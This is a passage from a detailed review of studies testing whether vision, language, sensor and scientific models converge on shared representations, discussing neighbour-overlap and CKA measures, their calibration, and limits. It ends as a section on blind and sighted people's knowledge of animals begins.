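Gröger and colleagues tested for agreement about distances as well as neighbours, using a version of CKA in which only very close items count as similar. After calibration, most pairs of models scored no better than they did with shuffled captions. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because networks with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but not the other way round.

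The evidence about distances is less convincing than the evidence about neighbours. Before calibration, this version of CKA gave scores near 1, probably because almost every item counted as similar only to itself. With so few similarities to compare, the test could easily miss real agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) addresses this question by measuring relations and distances separately, both among near neighbours and across the whole collection.

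Calibrating against shuffled captions can't show how fine the agreement is. A shuffled caption usually describes something from a different category than the photograph, so two models can beat the baseline by agreeing on categories alone. Shuffling captions only among photographs of the same category would test for finer agreement.

### Larger collections

Koepke and colleagues tested for fine agreement by enlarging the collection. A set of 1,024 assorted Wikipedia images may contain only a few vehicles besides a given car, so both models match the car to those because nothing is closer. Among millions of images, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same make of car, so their matches differ even though both are good.

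After removing duplicates, the researchers looked for neighbours of the 1,024 original images in two larger collections, one of a million images from Wikipedia and one of 15 million captioned web images from LAION. With a DINOv2 vision model and an OpenLLaMA language model, the neighbour score for $k = 10$ fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million images. For $k = 1$ it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When they instead set $k$ to 1% of the collection's size, the score stayed steady.

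A calculation shows why this pattern suggests coarse agreement. Suppose two models sort a collection into the same 50 categories of equal size, and each model then picks an item's neighbours at random from that item's category.

| Items in collection | Items per category | $k$ | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 10/19, or 0.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 10 | 10/19,999, or 0.0005 |
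| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000/19,999, or 0.50 |

These models agree only on categories. As the collection grows, their score drops sharply if $k$ stays fixed but holds steady if $k$ grows too. The models are the same in every row. The score drops because the same $k$ is a finer test in a larger collection.

The score doesn't always collapse in large collections. Koepke and colleagues compared two sizes of OpenLLaMA on the same captions and two sizes of DINOv2 on the same images. With $k = 1$, the language models scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every collection size up to one million, and the vision models scored between 0.35 and 0.45. The models in each pair are closely related, so they set a demanding standard. DINOv2 and CLIP, which learned in different ways, agreed less than the two DINOv2 models did. Still, scores within one kind of data fell by half at most over the same range,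 whereas the score between images and text fell about fiftyfold.

The drop also persisted when the researchers chose the best layers separately for each collection, rewrote the captions as descriptions of about 500 words, or used other models, including CLIP. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with a video model and an audio model, using collections of up to 100,000 clips.

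Relative to chance, though, agreement increased. A score of 0.135 among 1,024 items is about 14 times the chance level, and 0.008 among 15 million is about 12,000 times. In the example with 50 categories, the ratio to chance would stay near 50. The real models therefore share something narrower than a few broad categories. Their score of 0.008 is what they would get if both picked at random from the same 1,250 or so of the 15 million items.

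That figure may overstate the agreement. When Koepke and colleagues examined nearest neighbours that still matched in the large collections, most were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. They also reject the comparison with chance, since models with identical representations would have the same neighbours at every scale. This is a fair but strict standard for the claim that models converge on one representation, and even two DINOv2 models fall well short of it.

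### Stronger language models

Huh and colleagues predicted that as language models improved, they would agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested this on 55 language models, 19 from the 2024 work and 36 newer ones. Using the original 1,024 pairs, they fitted a straight line to the older models and checked how well it predicted the newer models' neighbour scores. The statistic $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the newer models' average every time, and negative for worse predictions.

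The result depended on how a language model's ability was measured. The line had some success when ability meant predicting Wikipedia text ($R^2 = 0.49$) or common-sense inference (0.30). It failed when ability meant performance on tests of science questions, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, where $R^2$ ranged from −0.58 to −1.75. Newer models scored higher on those tests than older ones but did not agree more with DINOv2.

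Even the partial success did not hold when the analysis changed. When the researchers separated models with only basic training from those with further training, in a slightly different sample, the line failed for both groups on all six tests. It also failed on all six when they replaced neighbour overlap with calibrated CKA or RSA. Curves fitted without assuming a straight line flattened too, which is useful evidence because a negative $R^2$ alone could mean only that agreement is rising more slowly than before.

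The limit might lie in the vision models. Koepke and colleagues used only DINOv2, in four sizes, for this test. With video, Gröger and colleagues found that agreement rose clearly with the language model's ability only for their two largest video models, and they suspect that the smaller ones limited the agreement. The newest of the 55 language models are open models from 2025, such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, so the test doesn't cover the most capable systems of 2026.

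### When one caption fits many images

The 2024 experiment paired each image with exactly one caption. Outside such datasets, one caption can fit many images and one image can have many captions. Even in the Wikipedia data, about a quarter of the images have more than one caption.

Suppose a collection contains twelve pictures for the caption "a dog on a beach". The vision model's nearest neighbours for one of them will mostly be the other eleven. The language model has only one caption for all twelve, so that caption's nearest neighbours are captions of other scenes. The overlap between the two sets of neighbours will be close to zero, even though both models have grouped the pictures sensibly.

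Koepke and colleagues produced this effect with a dataset that has twelve generated images for each caption. As they added the images, the neighbour score for $k = 10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. Adding captions to a fixed set of images had a similar effect. They conclude that this drop results from a limitation of neighbour overlap and is not evidence that the models disagree.

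On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the researchers increased the number of photographs per class from 1 to 49. The neighbour score with fixed $k$ fell again, while CKA and RSA stayed steady. So the two layouts already differed in their details, rather than drifting apart as the collection grew, and only a dense collection contains neighbours close enough to reveal the difference.

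### Longer captions

Some disagreement must come from what captions leave out. In the Wikipedia data, the caption "Town hall" occurs 2,361 times. A language model that receives only those words can't tell one town hall from another, however capable it is.

Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash model describe the ImageNet photographs at seven lengths, from one short sentence to more than 1,000 words. For comparison, they measured how well vision models agreed with one another on the photographs and how well language models agreed on the descriptions. They calibrated all these scores against shuffled pairs.

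Longer image descriptions raised the agreement between vision and language, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. When the researchers repeated the test on the 1,024 Wikipedia images, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82. Language models reading the same descriptions agreed with each other far more, with an RSA of 0.92 to 0.99. The researchers infer that missing information explains part of the gap and that the rest comes from how the models organize the information they have.

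The plateau could partly reflect how the descriptions are written and encoded, which would weaken this inference. Each language model's vector is an average over all the words of a description, so a detail in one sentence out of thirty may have little effect on it. Gemini may also leave out things that affect a vision model's vectors but are hard to put into words.

The apparent size of the remaining gap depends on the measure. The next table gives the agreement between vision and language on ImageNet as a share of the agreement between vision models.

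| Measure | What it compares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Mostly the largest differences between photographs | 83–92% |
| RSA between classes | Distances between the average positions of classes | about 84% |
| RSA within classes | Distances between photographs of the same class | 77–85% |
| RSA over all photographs | Distances between all photographs | 51–58% |

CKA is higher than overall RSA because it gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most. This weight depends on the product of the variances in the two networks, so a direction with ten times the variance in both networks counts a hundred times as much. RSA, as Koepke and colleagues calculate it, compares only the order of the distances and counts every distance equally.

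The researchers kept only the few directions with the most variance in each network, then added the others back to see where the agreement lies. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. CKA barely changed, since those three directions made up 80% of its weight. Each model's own ordering of the photographs depends on the other directions, so they aren't noise. RSA fell by no more than 0.02 when the researchers compared two vision models or two language models in the same way.

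Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure but organize fine structure differently. They compare the models to animals, drawing on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each species lives in its own perceptual world (*Umwelt*) and that these worlds only partly overlap.

Their own figures complicate this account, because agreement within classes is closer to its ceiling than agreement over all photographs. With 1,000 classes, only about one pair in a thousand comes from the same class, so the low overall score must come almost entirely from pairs in different classes. Agreement is much higher when each class is reduced to its average, so the models seem to differ most in how they compare individual photographs across classes. For example, one model might place a dog on a beach closer to a cat on a sofa, while another places it closer to a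 boat on a beach.

### What counts as local

Gröger and colleagues find that local agreement survives, while Koepke and colleagues find that it collapses, but they mean different things by "local". Gröger and colleagues count an item's ten nearest neighbours as local. Ten out of 1,024 is about the nearest 1%, which Koepke and colleagues regard as coarse. In a collection of one million images, the nearest 1% would be 10,000. In their view, the local agreement that survives calibration and the global agreement that fades both reflect the same coarse overlap.

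The measurements themselves are compatible. Both studies find that vision and language models agree about which items are in the nearest 1%, and that this agreement rose with the ability of the language models in the 2024 sample. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend disappeared in the collection of one million when they kept $k$ at 10, and returned when they raised $k$ to 1% of the collection. Gröger and colleagues varied $k$ only from 10 to 100 among about 1,000 items, so they did not measure agreement at scales finer than about 1%.

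The studies also agree more about global structure than their summaries suggest. Koepke and colleagues used the same kind of calibration and still found high CKA between vision and language when the captions were detailed. They argue that the short Wikipedia captions limited what Gröger and colleagues could find. But both studies found a similar trend, as calibrated CKA did not rise with ability among the newer language models in Koepke and colleagues' study either.

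In January 2026, before either critique appeared, Phillip Isola, senior author on the 2024 paper, told Quanta Magazine that half the research community thought the hypothesis obvious and the other half thought it obviously wrong. Koepke and colleagues thank him for discussing their disagreements. One possible defence, already in the 2024 paper, is that missing information should limit agreement. The plateau in the caption experiment is some evidence that missing information doesn't explain the whole gap, though the doubts about long descriptions weaken that evidence.

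### What a low score leaves open

All these scores measure how networks arrange items, not which distinctions they encode.

The two cameras that give shape and colour opposite weights (3 to 1 and 1 to 3) capture the same distinctions. But among a red cube, a blue cube, a red ball and a blue ball, the red cube's nearest neighbour is the blue cube for the first camera and the red ball for the second, and the nearest neighbours of the other three objects differ in the same way. With $k = 1$ the cameras' neighbour score is 0, below the chance level of 1/3, and their CKA is 0.6. Yet stretching one axis and shrinking the other would turn one camera's vectors into the other's.

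Some measures are unaffected by such stretching. Canonical correlation analysis, which finds matching directions in two sets of vectors, would give the cameras a perfect score. But it is unreliable when the vectors have about as many dimensions as there are items. In the simulations by Gröger and colleagues, its average score for unrelated vectors was highest in that case.

Neighbour overlap can be equally low whether two models weight the same distinctions differently or one model lacks a distinction. In the example of the two cars, the vision model might group cars by pose and the language model by make. The vision model may still encode the make, and a detailed caption may give the language model the pose, in which case both models have both distinctions but weight them differently. If the caption is short and doesn't mention the pose, the language model lacks that distinction.

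Koepke and colleagues show that models of the same kind order fine structure consistently. Within ImageNet classes, for example, the orderings of different language models agreed at 0.94 to 0.98. They did not test whether vision and language models encode the same fine distinctions. A direct test would be to choose a distinction, such as the pose of a car, and train a simple classifier for each network to detect it from that network's vectors. If both classifiers succeeded on new examples, both networks would encode the distinction, even if they arranged the cars differently. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a network could encode the distinction in a form that a simple classifier can't use.

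Networks can also behave alike when their internal representations differ, as Koepke and colleagues note, citing two 2025 studies by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues. *Reality and Practice*, a philosophical reading of the 2024 hypothesis, argues that a kernel describes only how items relate to one another, which by itself doesn't justify the Platonic claim about a reality behind the data.

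### Agreement varies from image to image

An average score can also hide large differences between items. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, looked for these differences in the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. (Brian Cheung is also an author of the 2024 paper, but this study does not respond to the critiques.)

They took four vision models with different training and rotated their vectors to match a common layout as closely as possible. If $N_i$ holds model $i$'s vectors, $T_i$ is its rotation and $J$ is the common layout, the method minimizes

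$$\sum_i \lVert N_i T_i - J \rVert^2.$$

Rotating a model's vectors doesn't change the distances between them. For each image, the researchers then measured how far the models' vectors remained from the common layout. A small average distance means that the vision models agree about the image.

Images on which the vision models agreed also produced more agreement between vision and language, up to twice as much for some pairs of models. The measure was a form of CKA restricted to each item's ten nearest neighbours. In a further test, Hosseini and colleagues removed the quarter of images on which the vision models disagreed most. Agreement with language rose for every pairing of the four vision models with the twelve language models. It fell when they instead removed the quarter with the least disagreement.

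The differences between images are partly shared across models. When the researchers built the common layout from three vision models, the fourth tended to place the images those three disagreed on far from the layout. The correlations were modest, between 0.21 and 0.43.

Nobody has yet identified what the high-agreement images have in common. They may each show a single familiar object that nearly any vision model would put in the same category and any caption would name. Two of the four vision models also learned from captions, so the common layout may favour features that people tend to write about. The comparison used ten neighbours among about a thousand images, so it measures the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues describe. Repeating it with millions of images would show whether vision and language also agree in fine detail on some of them.

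## Experiments and models with other sensors

Vision and language models may agree because of the choices of the people who took the photographs and wrote the text. The audio and video clips that Koepke and colleagues compared with language models also came with captions. Other sensors offer a cleaner test, as long as the two learners don't agree for another reason, such as training on the same labels or having a researcher fit a map between them.

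### Varying what two inputs share

Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, made artificial data so that they knew exactly what two inputs had in common. Each input was a string of random bits, some of which also appeared in the other input. A fixed rule computed a label from eight bits. The researchers varied how many of those eight appeared in only one input, from none to all eight. They then trained one network to predict the label from the first input and another to predict it from the second.

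They also scrambled the second input with an invertible function that had several layers. This changed the input's format without losing information, so they could separate the effect of an unfamiliar format from that of missing information.

When the label used only shared bits, a deeper second network could compensate for the scrambling, and the two networks' CKA rose. As more bits became private, the highest CKA of any pair of networks fell, and extra depth still made the networks more accurate but no longer reliably raised their CKA. Accuracy and similarity were strongly correlated when all the bits were shared. The typical correlation shrank towards zero as bits became private, and it was sometimes negative with more than three private bits.

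What a network learns depends on its training labels as well as its inputs. On the table of cubes and balls, suppose one network receives the camera's signals, another receives the probe's, and both are trained to answer the same question. If the question is whether an object is a ball, both networks learn to separate balls from cubes. If the question is whether it is red or warm, the camera's network learns colour and the probe's network learns warmth. If each network keeps only the information it uses, their CKA is 1 for the first question and 0 for the second, even though both sensors register shape in both cases.

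In this experiment, extra depth made up for scrambling but not for missing information. This result is only weak evidence against Wentworth's view that greater capability makes up for different sensors, because he means general-purpose systems and these networks learned a single label. The bits are also independent, so even an ideal learner could not infer a hidden bit from the ones it receives.

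Tjandrasuwita and colleagues then used the Wikipedia images and captions from Huh and colleagues' 2024 experiment. They deleted a share of the characters in each caption and replaced a share of the pixels in each image with noise. Vision and language models agreed less as the damage increased. With 5% damage, the language models that agreed most with DINOv2 were also the best at predicting text, but at 25% this relationship had disappeared. The researchers describe the damage as an increase in unique information, but it mainly destroys information. A language model may also have trouble with misspelled words that a person could still read.

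Their last test used recordings of real people and objects. One dataset pairs pictures of handwritten digits with recordings of someone saying the same digit. The pairs were matched by digit alone, so a picture and its recording have only the digit in common, and it can nearly always be identified from either one. The digit is therefore close to an exact natural latent. The more similar an image network was to the best audio network, the more accurate it tended to be (correlation 0.94), and the same held for audio networks compared with the best image network (0.97). But all these networks were trained to name the digit, so the labels alone would have made them more similar.

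Four other datasets contain videos of people talking, and the networks had to detect sentiment, humour or sarcasm from the picture, the sound or the words. Here the correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.53. Each was calculated from only 30 networks, so values between about −0.36 and 0.36 are hard to distinguish from zero.

### Predicting a surface from sound or vibration

Tan and colleagues worked with recordings from a machine that slides across 118 surfaces at different speeds, directions and pressures. One sensor records sound and the other records acceleration. The researchers used 80 surfaces for training, 19 for development and 19 for the final test, which ran as follows:

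1. They summarized each training surface by three numbers and built a model that turns these numbers, together with the settings of a scan, into a predicted acceleration spectrum. This response model then stayed fixed.
2. For each sensor, they fitted a separate map from a few recordings of a surface to its three numbers.
3. For each test surface, one map received sound from six or seven simple scans, and the other received acceleration from a different set of simple scans.
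4. The response model used each set of three numbers to predict 67 further scans, and the researchers measured how far apart the two predictions were.

Distances are given relative to how much the training surfaces vary around their average. Predictions from sound and from acceleration were 0.52 apart for the same surface and 2.31 apart on average for different surfaces. Each was about 1.11 from the prediction for an average surface. The distance from the average matters because two vague predictions could agree simply by staying close to it.

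These figures also give a rough measure of agreement. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two predictions for a surface, each measured from the prediction for an average one. Then

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2 - 2\,a\cdot b.$$

If $a$ and $b$ were unrelated, the distance would be about $1.11 + 1.11 = 2.22$, close to the figure for different surfaces. The actual distance of 0.52 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77.

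The two sensors' predictions agreed with each other on details more closely than they matched the measurements. Compared with always predicting the average surface, acceleration reduced the error by 31%, and sound reduced it by 14% or 17%, depending on the scans. Neither sensor's predictions of the details were very accurate, perhaps partly because the response model can express only what three numbers capture, while the real spectra contain more.

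Both maps learned to produce the same three numbers for each training surface. This shows that sound and acceleration contain enough common information for a shared description of surfaces, but not that two networks would learn that description if trained separately. The shared description also favours acceleration, because that is what the response model predicts. Tan and colleagues suggest repeating the test with sound as the target.

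### Agreement so far and actions not yet tried

Even complete agreement about past observations can leave the outcome of a new situation undetermined. Tan and colleagues prove this with an example in which a body's response to action A is $U$ and its response to action B is $V$, where $U$ and $V$ are independent standard normal variables. One sensor measures $U$ with some noise and another measures $V$. The new situation is performing both actions in a row, which nobody has yet done.

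Now consider two possible worlds, which differ only in the sign $\sigma$, either $+1$ or $-1$:

$$\text{A then B: } U + V + \sigma\gamma UV, \qquad \text{B then A: } U + V - \sigma\gamma UV,$$

with $\gamma > 0$. Single actions give the same results in both worlds, so a learner who has seen only single actions must make the same predictions in both. The true difference between the two orders is $2\gamma UV$ in one world and $-2\gamma UV$ in the other. If the learner predicts a difference of $C$, its squared error averaged over the two worlds is

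$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(C - 2\gamma UV)^2 + (C + 2\gamma UV)^2\big] = C^2 + 4\gamma^2U^2V^2.$$

The mean of $U^2V^2$ is 1, so the average error is at least $4\gamma^2$, and the learner's error must be at least that large in one of the worlds. Knowing $U$ and $V$ exactly would not help, because the learner would still lack the rule for combining them.

Two observers could therefore group bodies identically by how the bodies respond to single actions and still disagree about what happens when someone performs those actions in sequence. Neither has evidence about such sequences, so they need to share an assumption as well as data to agree on the outcome.

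The same paper tests one such assumption in a simulation of bodies that differ in stiffness, damping and yield force. Two models learned how each body responds to sequences made from three force pulses, A, B and C, in which A and B were never next to each other. One model predicted the response to a whole sequence at once. The other learned a rule for one small time step and applied it repeatedly. On familiar sequences, the whole-sequence model had an error of 0.004 and the step model 0.100, relative to a model that ignores differences between bodies. On the new sequences AB and BA, the whole-sequence model had an error of 0.840 and the step model 0.007.

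The step model assumes that the same law holds at every moment, which is true in the simulation. Unlike the other model, it also learned from the motion during the pulses. Because of this more detailed training, the experiment cannot show how much of the step model's advantage comes from the assumption. It does show that two models can both fit familiar cases fairly well and differ greatly on new ones.

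Tan and colleagues also combined a small release and slow loading, the two measurements of these bodies whose only common variable is stiffness. The error in predicting AB and BA was 0.55 from the release alone, 0.41 from the loading alone and 0.32 from both. The error rose to 0.84 when the researchers substituted evidence from another body with the same stiffness. The stiffness was still correct, but the prediction also depended on the other variables.

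### Different concepts from identical sensors

Disagreement between observers with different sensors is informative only if observers with the same sensors agree more. *Emergence of common concepts, symmetries and conformity in agent groups* (Möller and Polani, 2023) describes a case where even identical agents disagree. The simulated agent starts at a random cell in an 11-by-11 grid and senses which neighbouring cell has the strongest scent from a source at the centre. It moves one cell at a time and has a memory with only a few possible states. The researchers searched for the rule of behaviour that makes the memory hold as much information as possible about the starting cell after 15 steps.

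The best agents did this well. One with eight memory states retained 2.91 of a possible 3 bits. Each state represented a region, such as a triangle to the north or a diagonal strip to the north-east. But agents optimized separately divided the square differently, especially along the diagonals, because several divisions preserve about the same amount of information. Agents with the same sensors, world and goal could therefore form different concepts, even with limited memory.

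To find what a group of agents has in common, Möller and Polani look for a grouping $Y_*$ of the starting cells $R$ that maximizes

$$\sum_i \big[\,I(Y_*;Y_i) - \alpha\, I(R;Y_*)\,\big],$$

where $Y_i$ is the memory of agent $i$ and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The first term rewards information about each agent's concept, and the second penalizes detail. For eight agents with four memory states each, the result had nine groups. One was the centre of the square, which no individual agent had a concept for in any of the experiments. The common concept was also more symmetrical than the individual ones.

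The "common concept" differs from Gács and Körner's common information, which includes only what each observer can compute alone. An agent with four memory states cannot compute a variable with nine values. An analyst can construct the common concept by comparing the agents, and it separates the regions they agree about from those they divide differently.

Möller and Polani also rewired the agents after optimizing them. They swapped the four sensor signals, so that "north" might arrive as "east", and did the same with the four movements, but left each agent's rule of behaviour unchanged. Each set can be rearranged in 24 ways, which gives 576 combinations. The 16 best combinations kept the agent close to the common concept and mostly amounted to rotating or reflecting its regions. In a more complicated world with four scent sources, only four combinations were best.

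Swapping signals does not merge any groups of states, so the rewired sensor still distinguishes the same groups, and an agent that learned from scratch could use it equally well. The rewiring therefore tests whether an existing rule still works with new labels, and provides little evidence about sensors that register different things.

### Models that act

Robots learn from the results of movement, a source that language models lack. Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, trained a simulated agent in BabyAI, a simple world of coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. The agent received an instruction such as "pick up the blue key" and an image of its surroundings, and learned to act by imitating 10,000 demonstrations. Its language network started from random weights, so only learning to act shaped how it encoded instructions.

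The researchers compared the agent's encodings of 108 instructions with those of other models, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score. With 15 neighbours, the agent scored between 0.66 and 0.70 against three language models that predict the next word (Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek) and against BLIP, a model trained on images and text. Random vectors scored 0.13. Scores differed even among models trained on the same kinds of data. CLIP, which also learned from images and text, scored only 0.31, and BERT, which learned from text alone, scored 0.35.

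The wording of the instructions may explain most of this agreement. Each of the 108 instructions combines one of six phrases, such as "go to" or "avoid", with one of three objects and one of six colours, so each phrase occurs in 18 instructions. Suppose two models both place an instruction closest to the 17 others with the same phrase, and agree about nothing else. The table shows the scores they would get next to the actual scores of the agent and Llama.

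| Number of neighbours | Random vectors | Agent and Llama | Agreement on the phrase alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Agreement on the phrase would be more than enough to produce the observed scores. The scores are therefore not evidence that the models share anything finer, though this doesn't prove that the phrase is what they share. Both models also receive the same words, and even an untrained network might place sentences that share several words close together. Random vectors are too weak a baseline to rule this out.

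A second test, which rotated one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible, showed less agreement. The three language models were closest to the agent, with a mismatch of about 0.75 to 0.80 after rotation, where random vectors score about 1. BLIP's mismatch was above 0.85, despite its high neighbour score.

*Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares representations of actions instead of sentences. One model recognizes actions in videos, and another controls a simulated robot arm. The researchers trained the two separately, then fitted a linear map from each into a common space. On actions they had held back, they picked out the right match more than 60% of the time.

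This is harder to achieve than the BabyAI result, but language still connects the two models. The video model learned to match videos with text, and the robot's controller also receives a written instruction. A video and a robot's action count as a pair if they share an instruction, so the maps could succeed by recovering that instruction from each.

Zhu and colleagues also found better matching for actions that the models had recognized or performed correctly, and suggest that successful models represent the underlying reality better. A simpler explanation is that when the video model mistakes one instruction for another, its vector will probably be closer to the wrong match.

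### The same galaxies through different telescopes

Astronomy provides pairs of observations that need no captions. Two telescopes can record the same galaxy, and its position in the sky is enough to match the records. Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, used four sources:

- Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC), a camera on a large ground-based telescope, which records visible light.
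- The DESI Legacy Imaging Survey, which also photographs the sky from the ground in visible light.
- The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), which records infrared light from space.
- DESI spectra, which give a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength as a single row of numbers, with no picture.

The study tested eleven families of models, most of which had learned from everyday photographs, some with text. Only AstroPTv2 had trained mainly on galaxy images, and another family, Specformer, encodes spectra. None received further training for these tests.

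The researchers first tested how much information about galaxies' physical properties the image models' vectors contain. Using 45,000 galaxies, they fitted a linear formula that predicts three properties from each model's vectors: redshift, which indicates distance; the total mass of the stars; and the rate at which new stars form relative to that mass. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that the formula explains, for three of the models.

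| Model | Telescope | Redshift | Stellar mass | Relative star formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, smallest version | HSC | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| ViT, smallest version | JWST | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| AstroPTv2, largest version | HSC | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| AstroPTv2, largest version | JWST | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| V-JEPA 2, largest version | HSC | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA 2, largest version | JWST | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |

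Each model recovered mass better from the infrared images and star formation better from the visible ones. Astronomers would expect this, because most infrared starlight comes from the small, long-lived stars that make up most of a galaxy's stellar mass, while recently formed stars show up more in visible and ultraviolet light. The telescopes are like a camera and a probe that both register every feature, but with different amounts of noise. Larger models generally recovered more. Training on galaxies gave no clear advantage, since V-JEPA 2, which learned from ordinary images and video, did at least as well as AstroPTv2 on almost every measure.

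### Agreement between telescopes

Borrell and colleagues then compared how models arrange galaxies seen through different instruments. They used the mutual nearest-neighbour score with ten neighbours, calibrated against shuffled pairs as Gröger and colleagues recommend. In models that recovered more physics, a galaxy's neighbours in HSC images were more similar to its neighbours in each of the other three sources. CKA, which compares the whole layout, showed no such trend between HSC and the other two sets of images, and only a borderline one between HSC and spectra. Here too, better models had more similar neighbours across instruments, but not clearly a more similar layout overall.

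In the two image comparisons, the same network encoded both pictures of a galaxy. These comparisons change the instrument but not the learner, so they do not show that separate learners converge. A large, bright galaxy may look large and bright through both telescopes, and a single network would then tend to encode the two pictures similarly.

The comparison between images and spectra is much more useful. An image and a spectrum, which is a row of brightness values, have almost nothing in common in form, and different networks encoded them. According to the paper, Specformer had been trained only on spectra, and the image networks had never been given one. The trend still held after the researchers controlled for model family and size.

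The paper is unclear about how Specformer was trained. Its list of models gives the training as "contrastive", but according to an appendix, Specformer trained solely on spectra. If the version in the study had been trained to match spectra with images of galaxies, it would have learned to agree with the images, and the result would mean much less.

The effect is also small. The paper's slopes make sense only if the scores are percentages, as they are elsewhere in the paper. If so, an increase of 0.1 in $R^2$ went with 0.45 percentage points more agreement between images and spectra, or about 0.05 more shared neighbours out of ten. In most of the model families, the best and worst versions differ by less than 0.1 in $R^2$.

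A fairer assessment accounts for the size of the sample. This comparison uses 18,600 galaxies, so a galaxy's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 0.05%, and random choices would agree only about 0.05% of the time. The test is therefore about twenty times finer than the 2024 comparison of images and captions. The corresponding increases were 6.3 percentage points for JWST images and 1.9 for Legacy images, but the JWST sample has 1,670 galaxies and the Legacy sample has 102,000, so the order of the three increases is weak evidence of which instruments are most alike.

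### What human choices remain

The pairing of the networks' inputs did not depend on anyone's description of a galaxy, and Specformer did not learn from human photographs. If it trained only on spectra, its agreement with the image networks cannot come from what photographers and writers find interesting. Among these studies, this is the best evidence that some agreement occurs without captions.

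People still influenced both the images and the networks that processed them. The researchers chose three bands of wavelengths to display as red, green and blue, adjusted the contrast and cropped every image to the same angle of sky. Most of the image networks had learned from photographs that people took and often labelled. These choices could help a network notice a galaxy's shape or colour, but they would produce agreement with spectra only if shape or colour were related to the spectrum.

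It is harder to determine what the networks agree about. Apparent brightness alone would produce some agreement, and it is related to the physical properties in the study. For example, telescopes detect only the brighter galaxies at great distances, and these tend to be massive. Networks could therefore arrange galaxies in similar ways by brightness without having a concept of mass.

Borrell and colleagues tested the role of physics by removing the directions in the vectors that best predict the three properties. Agreement fell in all 21 pairs of networks they tried, but it did not fall when they removed random directions. Both networks in each pair encoded HSC images, so the result shows what two networks share when their data come from the same instrument. The same test on images and spectra would be more relevant, especially if it also removed brightness.

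Models showed limited agreement even on images from the same telescope, where versions of DINOv3 shared, on average, between 15% and 24% of each image's ten nearest neighbours with the other families of models. Low agreement between instruments therefore comes partly from differences between networks, as with the agents that divided the same square in different ways.

DINOv3 is also the clearest exception to convergence. Its smaller versions learned by imitating the largest one. As these versions increased in size, their agreement with the largest model on JWST images rose from 28% to 41%, but their agreement with the other families fell from 23% to 16%, even though their ability to predict physical properties held steady or improved.

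This exception affects the main results, because the researchers left DINOv3 out of the tests that relate agreement to physics. In an earlier test that included DINOv3, agreement rose with model size in 60 of 96 comparisons, where about 48 would be expected by chance. It rose in 51 of 69 comparisons without DINOv3, but in only 9 of 27 for DINOv3 alone. The researchers report all these figures and say they excluded DINOv3 because it follows a statistically different pattern. Still, the positive trends come from a set of models that leaves out the family that most clearly showed the opposite trend.

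A second exception is PaliGemma, which joins an image encoder to a language model. Its larger versions have a larger language model but the same size of image encoder. They recovered no more physics than the smallest version, and the largest recovered less than the others. Total size is evidently a poor measure of an observer's capability when the added capacity is in a part that contributes little to the task.

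### Molecules, materials and proteins

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) extends the question to models that predict the behaviour of matter. It uses two datasets of molecules, two of materials and one of proteins. The models differ in input type, design and training task. The paper reports that their representations are significantly similar and become more similar as the models perform better.

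This comparison uses no captions, but it also depends little on sensors. The datasets of molecules and materials contain the results of quantum-mechanical calculations, so the models learn from a physical theory that people had already worked out. Two models may receive the same structure in different formats, which is closer to the scrambled bits than to a camera and a touch probe. The formats can also differ in content. For instance, a list of which atoms are bonded leaves out their exact positions.

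The paper compares the models on structures like those in their training data and on unfamiliar ones. High similarity on unfamiliar structures would be hard to interpret by itself. If two models represented only a simple property of these structures, such as the number of atoms, they would arrange them identically but fail to distinguish most of them. A useful test of convergence therefore has to measure how much the models can still predict as well as how similar their representations are.

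## Blind and sighted people as differently equipped observers

Apart from their lack of sight, people born blind usually have much the same bodies and needs as sighted people, live in the same society and speak the same language. Comparing the two groups is therefore a natural experiment on what sight contributes to concepts.

The philosopher John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might repeat the fact while believing that "yellow" described the flower's texture. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has since tested what blind adults actually know.

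### What animals look like

Most people, blind or sighted, have never touched a rhino or a shark, so touch is a poor substitute for sight in learning about large animals. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave animal names in print or Braille to 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people of similar age and education. A second sighted group, tested online, provided reference answers for some tasks.

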